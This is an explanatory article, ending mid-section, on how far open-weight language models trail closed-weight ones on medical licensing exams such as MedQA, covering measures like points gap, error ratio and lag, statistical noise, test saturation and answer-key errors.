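# Closed-weight and open-weight language models on medical licensing exams: how large the gap is and whether it is narrowing

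## The exams, the models and three ways to measure the gap

A medical licensing exam is a national test that doctors must pass before they may practise on their own. Most of these exams rely on multiple-choice questions, many of which briefly describe a patient, and anyone with the answer key can mark them. That makes them a convenient test for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give a model the questions, count the right answers and compare the total with what a human candidate needs to pass.

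Closed-weight models run only on their developer's computers, and users pay to send them questions. Anyone can download open-weight models, so a hospital can run them on its own machines, which matters where patient records may not leave the building. Closed-weight models have usually scored higher on medical exams. Researchers disagree about how much higher and whether the gap is shrinking, partly because they count different things.

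### Licensing exams and their neighbours

The best-known exam is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which candidates take in three stages during and after medical school. China's CNMLE has 600 questions in most of the studies pooled in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025). Poland's LEK has about 200 questions and is for final-year students and recent graduates. Studies also use two Brazilian exams: Revalida, for doctors with a foreign degree, and ENAMED, which started in 2025 and tests students finishing their degree in Brazil. All of these exams test roughly whether a candidate knows the minimum that a general doctor should know.

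Spain's MIR is often listed with licensing exams, but Spanish graduates take it to compete for specialist training posts, so a candidate's rank matters more than a pass mark. India's postgraduate entrance exams are of the same type, and *MedMCQA* (2022) collects about 194,000 questions from Indian entrance exams. Board exams come later, at the end of specialist training. These types of exam should be kept separate because models can perform differently on them. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) compared models with human candidates on the LEK and on Poland's board exam, the PES. The models did about as well as a typical medical student on the LEK, but on the PES even the best model scored below the median candidate in more than 30% of specialties.

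### How a model sits an exam

A short program puts each question and its lettered options into a prompt, sends it to the model, picks the letter out of the reply and checks it against the answer key. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) published their prompt templates in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* The simplest ends with "among A through D, the answer is", so the model only has to add a letter. Another ends with "Let's think step by step". The model then writes out some reasoning and gives the letter in response to a follow-up prompt.

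One of their examples concerns a nine-year-old boy with acute leukaemia who develops a fever and a low white-cell count three days after chemotherapy. His cancer cells carry a swap of material between chromosomes 9 and 22. Candidates must choose the factor that most strongly suggests a poor outcome: his age, the chromosome change, the fever with the low count, or the way the illness first appeared. The correct answer is the chromosome change. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, chose it when prompted to use step-by-step inductive reasoning, but chose age when prompted to think like a medical expert. Even the correct response was muddled, noting that children generally do better than adults and then concluding that all the factors were bad signs. It still counted as correct because the marking considers only the chosen letter.

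The way an exam is run can change a model's score substantially. Llama 2 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, scored 43.4% on MedQA (a public set of US-style questions) when it had to answer immediately. With five worked examples and written reasoning, it scored 57.4%. When Liévin and colleagues ran it 50 times on each question and took the majority answer, it scored 62.5%. The procedure alone added 19 points, so a comparison between two models means little unless both were tested the same way. For this reason, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models an identical prompt in *From Small to Large*. Current models also tend to write out their reasoning unprompted because their developers trained them to, and these are called reasoning models.

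### Where MedQA comes from

Many of the figures in this field are based on MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, which has questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. "MedQA" on its own usually means the English part, which has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set.

According to the appendix to the MedQA paper, the researchers scraped the English questions from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Papers routinely describe these as USMLE questions, but MedQA as a whole mixes real exam questions with mock ones. To stay within fair-use law, the researchers shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each English question, leaving four, so guessing scores 25%. MedQA is practice material in the style of the US exam, and a high score on it is not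 a score on the live exam, whose questions the organisers keep confidential. The MedQA questions have been on the open web for years, so some of them may have been in a model's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination.

Jin and colleagues also found that 98 of 100 sampled English questions described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, a treatment or something else that followed from the case. In the mainland Chinese sample, only 25 did, and the other 75 asked for a single piece of knowledge. For that reason alone, apart from any effect of language, a model's score on one country's exam may not predict its score on another's.

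One of the two human scores used as reference lines is 60%, roughly what a candidate needs to pass the USMLE. Kasagga and colleagues applied it to every country in their review, but it is a rule of thumb, and official pass marks can change from year to year. *JMed48k* (2026), which covers Japanese exams for eleven health professions, shows that the pass mark for physicians rose by 7 points between 2021 and 2024.

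The other line is 87%, which Liévin and colleagues and several later papers label the expert score. It probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which gives about 87% as the accuracy of US candidates at the 95th percentile. If so, it is the score of a very strong exam candidate rather than of specialists tested on MedQA. Jin and colleagues deliberately gave no human score, because students' results range from almost perfect to failing.

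### Closed-weight, open-weight and open source

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, but keep those of closed-weight (also called proprietary) models private and sell access instead.

"Open source" is a narrower term than "open weight". The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) counts a model as "fully open" if it carries a recognised open-source licence such as Apache or MIT. Others also require the training data and code. Some developers publish weights but restrict their use, and the research group Epoch AI labels those models separately. These distinctions don't affect exam scores, so for measuring the gap, a model counts as open-weight if other people can download and run its weights.

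The label "open-weight" or "closed-weight" applies to each model separately, because a company can release both kinds. In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, has open weights, while its Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is available only through Alibaba's service. OpenAI's flagship models are closed, but it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

Misclassifying a model as open or closed can reverse a result. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, two closed models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, tied for the top MedQA score. A reader who thinks of Qwen as an open developer would mistake the tie for a sign that open models had caught up.

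### Points, errors and months

Suppose a closed model answers 90% of questions correctly and an open one 80%. The *points gap* is the difference, 10 percentage points. The *error ratio* is the open model's error rate divided by the closed model's. Here that is 20% divided by 10%, or 2, so the open model makes twice as many mistakes.

The third measure, the *lag*, is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a test and an open-weight model first passing the same score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to measure it at a series of scores, such as every five percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several of these thresholds. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on its release on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months.

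These measures can give different answers about the same history. Take an invented case in which both groups halve their errors every year:

| | Closed errors | Open errors | Points gap | Error ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2 | 1 year |
| After one year | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 1 year |
| After two years | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2 | 1 year |

The points gap between open and closed models has shrunk by three quarters, but the ratio of their error rates hasn't changed, and open models still reach each score a year after closed models. (The lag in the first row assumes that closed models had a 40% error rate a year earlier.) These results are consistent, because the points gap shrank as a result of both groups now getting few questions wrong.

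The last two columns move together because, if both groups' errors halve every *h* years, an error ratio of *R* corresponds to a lag of *h* × log₂ *R* years. A ratio of 2 means a lag of one year if errors halve every year, but only six months if progress speeds up and they halve every six months. Lag therefore depends on how fast the whole field is improving as well as on the error ratio.

A steady gap in percentage points can be misleading because the ratio of error rates may still be growing. If closed models' error rate falls from 20% to 5% while open models' falls from 25% to 10%, the gap stays at 5 points, but open models go from making 1.25 times as many errors as closed models to making twice as many.

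The points gap is useful for deciding whether an open-weight model is good enough for a task, because it shows how many extra mistakes the model makes per hundred questions. The lag or the error ratio is better for judging whether open developers are keeping pace with closed ones, since the points gap shrinks on any test where both groups are nearing full marks.

Lag can be measured in full only for scores that open models have already reached. The LessWrong analysis therefore measures how old the closed models are that today's best open models match, rather than predicting when open models will match today's best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) similarly calculates lag as the open model's release date minus the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score. By that formula GLM-5.2, an open-weight model scoring 51 on a general index, was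 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach that level. The best closed model at the time scored 60, so an open model can have a short lag and still score well below the best closed one. Lag also depends on the test. The lags listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* since October 2025 are three to four months for general capability, but six to seven on specialised tests of hacking and furniture assembly.

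### When a test runs out of room

A test is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) requires, among other things, that a sound medical test reliably separate models of different ability. A saturated test can't do this, and the small gap it produces looks like convergence. If the top open model scores 95%, no closed model can beat it by more than 5 points, however much better it is. Lag also stops working as a measure, because there are hardly any score thresholds left to cross.

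MedQA is near that state. The two closed models at the top of Nananukul and Kejriwal's table both scored 94.7% on it. On MedBullets, a harder set of 303 questions, they scored 89.1% and 87.8%, a difference of only four questions.

### How much is luck

An exam has a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At 90% accuracy, that is about 1.65 points either way on MedQA's 1,273 questions and 4.2 points on 200 questions, about the length of a LEK paper. Many studies of national exams use a single paper of that size, so a lead of two or three points in them is weak evidence that one model is better.

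Sampling error affects the error ratio more than the points gap, because the ratio depends only on the wrong answers. In the last row of the table above, the error rates are 5% and 10%. On 200 questions, that means 10 mistakes against 20, and if the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 1 to 4. On 1,273 questions, it would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.7. As models improve, the error ratio becomes more informative than the points gap, but also harder to measure.

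Giving both models the same questions makes it much easier to tell whether one is better. Questions vary in difficulty, so if two models answer different sets, one may get the harder set. On a shared set, that source of luck largely cancels out, and the gap depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A gets 1,146 of the 1,273 MedQA questions right and model B gets 1,120, a lead of 2 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the interval around the lead is 2.4 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. But if the models are compared question by question, and they disagree on 100 questions, with A right on 63 and B on 37, the interval shrinks to about 1.5 points either way, which excludes zero. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no new questions. It does require each model's result on every question,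 so a reader who has only two published averages cannot do the calculation.

Noise comes from the models as well as from the sampling of questions, because most models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Translations of the same question are also not independent, because a model that misses one version will tend to miss the others. In Miller's example of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, counting all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, when the correct figure was 1.62. Errors of this sort seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small.

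Luck also affects the lag. The first model to pass a threshold is often one that scored unusually well by chance. If a test includes more closed models than open ones, the closed group has more chances of a lucky early pass, so the measured lag is too long.

### Which models to compare

The gap between closed and open models depends on which models are compared. Most headlines compare the best closed model with the best open one. That suits a question about the frontier, but readers learn little from it about the models that most people can run. It also favors the group with more entries, which has a better chance of a high top score.

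Comparing averages avoids that problem, but an average depends on which models are included. Kasagga and colleagues report pooled scores for four open-weight models. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.0%. The unweighted average of the four is 75.6%, lowered by LLaMA-13B, an early, small model with a score of 44.1% from a single study. The best closed model, OpenAI's o1, scored 95.4%, about 3 points above DeepSeek-R1 and about 20 points above the open-weight average.

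Comparing models of equal size would show whether open developers get as much performance from a given size as closed developers do, but closed developers rarely publish sizes. Size is also ambiguous, because many large models now use only part of their network for each word. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, stores 1.6 trillion numbers (its total parameters) and uses 49 billion of them at a time (its active parameters). An alternative is to compare an open and a closed model from the same developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.6 Luna. This holds the developer's methods roughly constant, although those two models came out eleven months apart.

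The most common flaw in these comparisons is a *release-date mismatch*, in which a study compares closed models with open ones that came out much earlier or much later. Nananukul and Kejriwal's fourteen models span two years, from Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 to GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. They were mainly interested in comparing small models with large ones, and they list the release dates, so readers can allow for the difference. Both closed models date from the summer of 2026 and every open one is older, so a comparison of the open and closed averages would measure age as well as openness.

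The invented example shows how large the effect can be. After one year, closed models get 10% of questions wrong and open models 20%, a gap of 10 points. A study that compares the new closed model with the previous year's open one finds error rates of 10% and 40%, a gap of 30 points and an error ratio of 4. A study that makes the opposite mistake, comparing the new open model with the previous year's closed one, finds an error rate of 20% for both and therefore no gap.

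## The view that the gap has closed

On this view, the best open-weight models now do as well on medical licensing questions as the best closed ones. Most of the evidence comes from text-only questions in English, on which open models were far behind in 2023 and almost level in 2026.

### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-R1

Liévin and colleagues wrote their paper in three stages. In July 2022 they tested InstructGPT, which answered about 46% of MedQA questions correctly. In December 2022 Codex, another closed OpenAI model, just reached the usual pass mark with 60.2% when they combined 100 sampled answers to each question. In September 2023 they added open-weight models and wrote that "open-source models are closing the gap," with Llama 2 70B scoring 62.5%.

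Llama 2 had caught up with Codex, but by then OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.1% and Google's Med-PaLM 2, a medically specialised model, 86.5%. Llama 2 was 23.6 points behind GPT-4 and made 2.7 times as many errors. On MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam questions, it was 20.1 points behind.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, nearly six times the size of Llama 2 70B. In *Comparing Open-source and Proprietary LLMs in Medical AI*, Hayat, Maslenkova and colleagues (2024) from the health company M42 tested it alongside four other open-weight models and five closed ones. They list release dates between February and September 2024 for all ten, so the open and closed models have no serious mismatch in age. Each model had to pick an answer letter without explaining its choice. Two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best, and the open models were competitive but generally behind.

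Hayat and colleagues concluded that the gap was narrowing. They tested the models only once, so that conclusion depends on comparing their results with earlier ones. It also depends on the test, since all ten models did well on the medical part of MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, but worse on NEJM-QA, a set of 614 board-exam questions.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, in January 2025. The table below lists the results in order. Its two middle rows use the pooled scores from Kasagga and colleagues, and the last row comes from Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 comparison.

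| Period | Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Points gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MedQA | GPT-4, 86.1% | Llama 2 70B, 62.5% | 23.6 | 2.7 |
| Mid-2024 | Licensing exams, pooled | GPT-4o, 89.4% | Llama 3.1 405B, 83.9% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Early 2025 | Licensing exams, pooled | o1, 95.4% | DeepSeek-R1, 92.0% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| September 2026 | MedQA | GPT-5.6 Luna, 94.7% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 94.4% | 0.2 | 1.04 |

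The points gap shrinks with each row, but the error ratio rises slightly between 2024 and 2025 because o1 made so few mistakes. The two middle rows combine results from different exams, so they show only roughly how the gap changed between the two MedQA comparisons.

### How firm is the 2025 result?

Kasagga and colleagues calculated the pooled figures from 120 evaluations in 41 studies. They used a network meta-analysis, which compares two models through a third when few studies have tested them together. The third model is usually GPT-4, which has 45 evaluations and a pooled score of 82.7%. The scores for o1 and R1 come from two evaluations each.

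Those evaluations used different exams. Both of o1's evaluations used US questions, 325 in one study and 323 in the other. R1 answered the same 323 US questions, but its other evaluation used 600 questions from the Chinese licensing exam. Models in general scored almost 8 points lower on the Chinese exam than on the US one, so the choice of exams lowers R1's average.

After Kasagga and colleagues adjusted for the exam, R1 moved ahead of o1, scoring 12.7 points above GPT-4 compared with 12.1 for o1. The 95% intervals ran from about 5 to 20 points for both, so either model could be several points better than the other. The adjustment also depends on the Chinese exam being equally hard for every model. If R1 is unusually good at Chinese exams, the adjusted figure for R1 is too high.

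Kasagga and colleagues also misdescribe R1. They call it retrieval-augmented, meaning that it looks up documents before answering, and say it is believed to be a refinement of "the GPT-4 framework". DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model, and R1 can answer from its weights alone. These errors don't affect the scores, but they undermine the explanation Kasagga and colleagues give for R1's success, that DeepSeek had adapted an existing design to a particular domain.

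DeepSeek also matched or beat OpenAI's models in other tests on US questions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* that R1 scored 92.5%, higher than the OpenAI models they tested. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, DeepSeek beat ChatGPT on all three stages of the exam, by 89% to 87%, 93% to 85% and 84% to 80%. Alibaba's Qwen scored only 71% to 78% on the same test, about the same as xAI's closed model, Grok, so DeepSeek's results don't represent open developers in general.

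R1 did less well in a larger set of studies. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) pooled results on English questions in the basic medical sciences, the subject of the first USMLE stage. R1 scored 86%, the same as Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o1 scored 90%, and Google's Gemini models scored 76%. In 2025, R1 therefore matched or beat some closed models but was probably still a little behind the best.

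### Why reviews have little to say about open models

The published reviews include very few open-weight models. *Large Language Models in Worldwide Medical Exams* (2024), a review by researchers in China, covers 709 exam results from 193 articles. OpenAI's GPT models account for 621 of the results, and open-weight models for about five. Of the 120 evaluations that Kasagga and colleagues reviewed a year later, only six were of open-weight models.

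Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, pooled 63 evaluations of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Claude, and Google's Gemini and Bard, but none of open-weight models. They searched for several closed products by name but no open-weight ones, although the general term "large language model" should have picked up some studies of open models. The search ended on 1 February 2025, twelve days after R1 came out, and the review appeared that November. They acknowledge that the many studies of OpenAI models may have biased their results.

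Even reviews that include other developers have little data on them. Of the 41 studies that Cheverko and colleagues pooled, 40 tested OpenAI models and only 12 tested models from any other company. The review also left out companies whose models appeared in fewer than five studies, which is a sensible way to get stable averages but excludes the developers that researchers have tested least.

The delay is getting longer across medical research. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 PubMed records. Among studies that named a model, the average time between the newest named model's release and the study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in spring 2026. Reviews covered models about ten months older than those in ordinary empirical studies. About 65% of the reviews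 that named a model covered a family that its developer had discontinued.

Reviews can understate the gap if many of their closed-model results come from GPT-3.5, or overstate it if their only open model is an early Llama. They are useful for the history up to early 2025, but they cannot show whether the gap has closed since. That requires testing recent closed and open models on the same questions.

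### Fourteen models on the same questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran such a test on 23 and 24 September 2026. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers: OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google. The larger models from OpenAI and Alibaba are closed and of unknown size, so the researchers added an open-weight model of known size from each company. In total, they tested twelve open-weight models and two closed ones.

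Nananukul and Kejriwal drew the 3,076 questions from four sets: all 1,273 in the MedQA test set, a sample of 1,000 from MedMCQA, 303 from MedBullets and 500 from PubMedQA. MedBullets has clinical cases for candidates preparing for the later stages of the US exam. PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a published study, rather than an exam question, and asks whether the answer to the study's research question is yes, no or maybe.

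The researchers set every model to make its answers as repeatable as possible. They ran all the models, including the open-weight ones, through online services, so the scores are for the versions available on those two days. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Weights | Released | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedBullets | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Closed | Jun 2026 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
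| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | Jul 2026 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Apr 2026 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 87.5 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | Apr 2026 | 94.0 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 77.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | Open | May 2025 | 92.0 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Open | Feb 2026 | 91.9 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Open | Mar 2026 | 91.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | Aug 2025 | 90.6 | 75.5 | 84.2 | 78.4 |
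| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | Apr 2025 | 89.9 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | Dec 2025 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 77.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | Open | May 2025 | 85.5 | 73.0 | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Open | Aug 2025 | 85.3 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| Ministral 8B | Open | Dec 2025 | 77.4 | 69.3 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | Jul 2024 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 77.8 |

On MedQA, the two closed models each scored 94.66%, with 68 mistakes, while the open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 94.42%, with 71. The ratio of open-model to closed-model errors was 1.04, down from 2.7 in 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also released two or three months before the closed models, which put it at a disadvantage.

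A three-question lead is too small to show that one model is better. The evidence would be clearest if GPT-5.6 Luna answered three questions that DeepSeek V4 Pro missed, and DeepSeek answered none that Luna missed. Even then, if two equally good models disagreed on three questions, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time.

MedQA alone would be weak evidence because it is nearly saturated. Nananukul and Kejriwal counted 668 questions, 52% of the test, that all twelve models from their original six pairs answered correctly, so those questions don't contribute to any gap in scores between these models. Eight of the twelve open-weight models now beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%, including one with only 9 billion parameters.

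Results on the other exam questions support this view better than MedQA does, because the models were further from full marks, which left more room for a gap to appear. On MedMCQA, the closed models led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 838 correct answers to 824, an error ratio of 1.09. A lead of 14 would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 50 questions. MedBullets was harder than MedQA for every model, and only a third of its questions were solved by all twelve. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best open model on MedBullets, answered 268 of 303 questions correctly, two fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna.

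PubMedQA can't show whether open models have caught up. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model on all three exam sets, outscored DeepSeek V4 Pro on it, and the best score in 2026 was only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4's in 2023. Yet PubMedQA accounts for 28 of the 46 questions by which DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Qwen 3.7 Plus overall.

A more serious weakness is that the near-tie depends on one developer, DeepSeek. Without its models, the best open-weight model on MedQA would be Google's MedGemma 27B, with 102 mistakes, 1.5 times as many as the closed leaders. The gap would be 3.0 points on MedMCQA and 4.9 on MedBullets. Some of the remaining open-weight models are more than a year older than the closed ones, so this comparison overstates how far behind their developers are. Still, the evidence shows that DeepSeek's models have drawn level with two closed models, while most other open-weight models have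 not.

That may be enough for a user who only needs one good model. DeepSeek V4 Flash also cost about a tenth as much per correct answer as GPT-5.6 Luna at the prices the researchers paid. But both DeepSeek models are very large, and the smaller models in the study trailed their larger counterparts by 8.7 points on average.

### The closed models that did not take part

The main objection is that Nananukul and Kejriwal left out the strongest closed models. They tested no Claude or Gemini models. Their two Google entries were open-weight MedGemma models, and they used one Claude model only to mark written answers and another only to check the answer keys. The tie with GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus therefore doesn't show that the gap with the best closed model has closed.

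In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues at New York University tested three general closed models and two AI tools sold for clinical use on 500 random MedQA questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4%. For the clinical tools, the researchers typed the questions into a browser by hand. OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%.

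GPT-5 scored 1.8 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose error rate was about 1.5 times GPT-5's. The two models answered different sets of questions under different conditions, and sampling error alone is about 2.1 points either way, so the lead might not be real. The other closed models' results support the objection less. Gemini 3 Pro was level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly below Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model that is probably far smaller.

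OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for clinicians, has since reported a much higher score. In August 2025 the company announced that its AI had scored 100% on the US licensing exam, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. But when Vishwanath and colleagues tried the public tool a month later, it missed about one MedQA question in ten. The public tool may not have been using the new reasoning model that the company had trained for the announcement.

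In September 2026, OpenEvidence's new model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Darwin is a research preview open only to institutional partners and researchers (TechTarget, *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*), so most clinicians cannot use it. It still counts if the comparison is with the best closed model in existence, and it beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5.6 points. The error ratio is undefined because Darwin made no errors.

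Defenders of the view can reply that some of the last few points may reflect faults in the test. They can also reply that the lead is still small, at less than a quarter of the gap in 2023, but that is a weak argument on a test so close to saturation.

### Mistakes in the answer key

MedQA's questions and answer key contain mistakes. In *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from MedQA and three other sets. One MedQA question tells the candidate to refer to "the summary above", but there is no summary, so the candidate can only guess.

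For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers asked US primary-care physicians to check MedQA systematically. The physicians first answered each question without seeing the official answer and noted any missing information. They were then shown the official answer and asked whether they would change theirs. The researchers withheld it at first because a doctor who knows the expected answer may not notice that the question lacks the facts to support it.

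The researchers then removed the questions that physicians had judged incomplete, wrongly keyed or ambiguous, and recalculated their model's accuracy. They did this once using the physicians' majority vote and once requiring unanimity. The number of questions counted as bad, and so the key's error rate, depends on how much agreement the researchers require.

Physicians also disagree with the answer key on many of the questions that models get wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a test on 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. Each clinician agreed with the key on 51% to 59% of the 319 questions. On 97 questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer.

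Not all of those 97 are mistakes in the answer key. Some questions may just be hard, and the clinicians had trained in Britain, where standard practice can differ from US practice. They had also read GPT-4's answer, which may have influenced them. The questions were unusually difficult, so the rate doesn't apply to MedQA as a whole. Still, the result suggests that a model's remaining "errors" include many questions on which doctors would disagree.

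Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to measure the effect on their own rankings. They gave 612 questions from their four sets to Claude Opus 5.5, which chose its own answer and then judged the official one. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined each complaint. The results depended heavily on how the models had done:

| Questions | Number checked | Key judged faulty or disputable |
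|---|---|---|
| All twelve models right (sample) | 60 | 0 |
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 |

The AI auditor marked the key as plainly wrong in only 22 of the 125 questions it flagged. It flagged most of the others as ambiguous or as having another equally defensible option. No clinician checked these judgements, and the auditor may share the blind spots of the models it is helping to assess. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had been tied.

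MedQA is cleaner than the other sets in one respect, with only 12 questions that all twelve models missed, compared with 48 in MedMCQA and 42 in PubMedQA. A correction for MedQA alone would therefore probably be smaller than two to three points.

If both models lose marks on the same bad questions, the points gap stays about the same, but the error ratio moves closer to 1 because the shared errors add equally to both counts. On MedQA, the closed leaders made 68 mistakes and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 71, an error ratio of 1.04. If 40 of each came from bad questions, the remaining mistakes would be 28 and 31, a ratio of 1.11, and the two would still be close to level.

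The correction matters more for GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's error rate was 5.6%, about 1.5 times GPT-5's 3.8%. If bad questions accounted for one percentage point of each rate, the ratio would be 1.6, and if they accounted for two, it would be 2.0. So faults in the answer key don't explain GPT-5's lead, and if the lead is real, they make the ratio look smaller than it is.

To score 100%, as Darwin did, a model must choose the official answer even where that answer is wrong or the question lacks the information needed. A doctor who answered every question correctly could therefore score lower. A model could get 100% by learning how exam writers think, or by having seen the questions and answers in training. Peer reviewers raised the problem of models having seen the answers when the New York University team submitted a later version of its study, according to an article in the medical journal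 JMIR. Darwin leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 71 questions, and on some of those DeepSeek's answer was probably as good as the official one.

GPT-5 is therefore the more useful comparison. It came out in August 2025, eight months before the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not clearly match GPT-5's score.

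## The view that open models stay a few months behind

Another possible explanation for the near-tie on MedQA is that open-weight models are improving about as fast as closed ones but reach each level some months later, and the delay doesn't show because scores on the exam are already near the maximum. Most of the evidence for this comes from general tests of mathematics, science, coding and other tasks, so it needs checking against medical tests.

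### How Epoch AI calculates a lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 on it, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. To estimate the lag in 2026, Epoch AI repeated the same steps for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Take the highest-scoring open-weight model available on that day.
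2. Look back through the models that had led the index up to then.
3. Find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than the open model.
4. Count the days since that date.

The average of these daily counts was four months.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

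The scores are estimates, so the third step requires a significant difference. Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample from its benchmark results, recalculates the index and compares the two models within each sample. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, because an open model that is probably a little worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score itself to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

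An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI measured how long open models took to reach each score that closed models had already reached, and averaged over scores instead of days. Here too, it counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, caught up after about 14 months. At times there was no gap. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

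The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the method changed between the two estimates and four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval. The gap in index points grew only slightly, from about 7 to about 8. Epoch AI thinks the 2026 figure may be too low, partly because closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

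### Two to six months at release

A daily average includes the weeks when the best open model is aging and has not been replaced, so measuring only on release days gives a shorter lag. Sebastian Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

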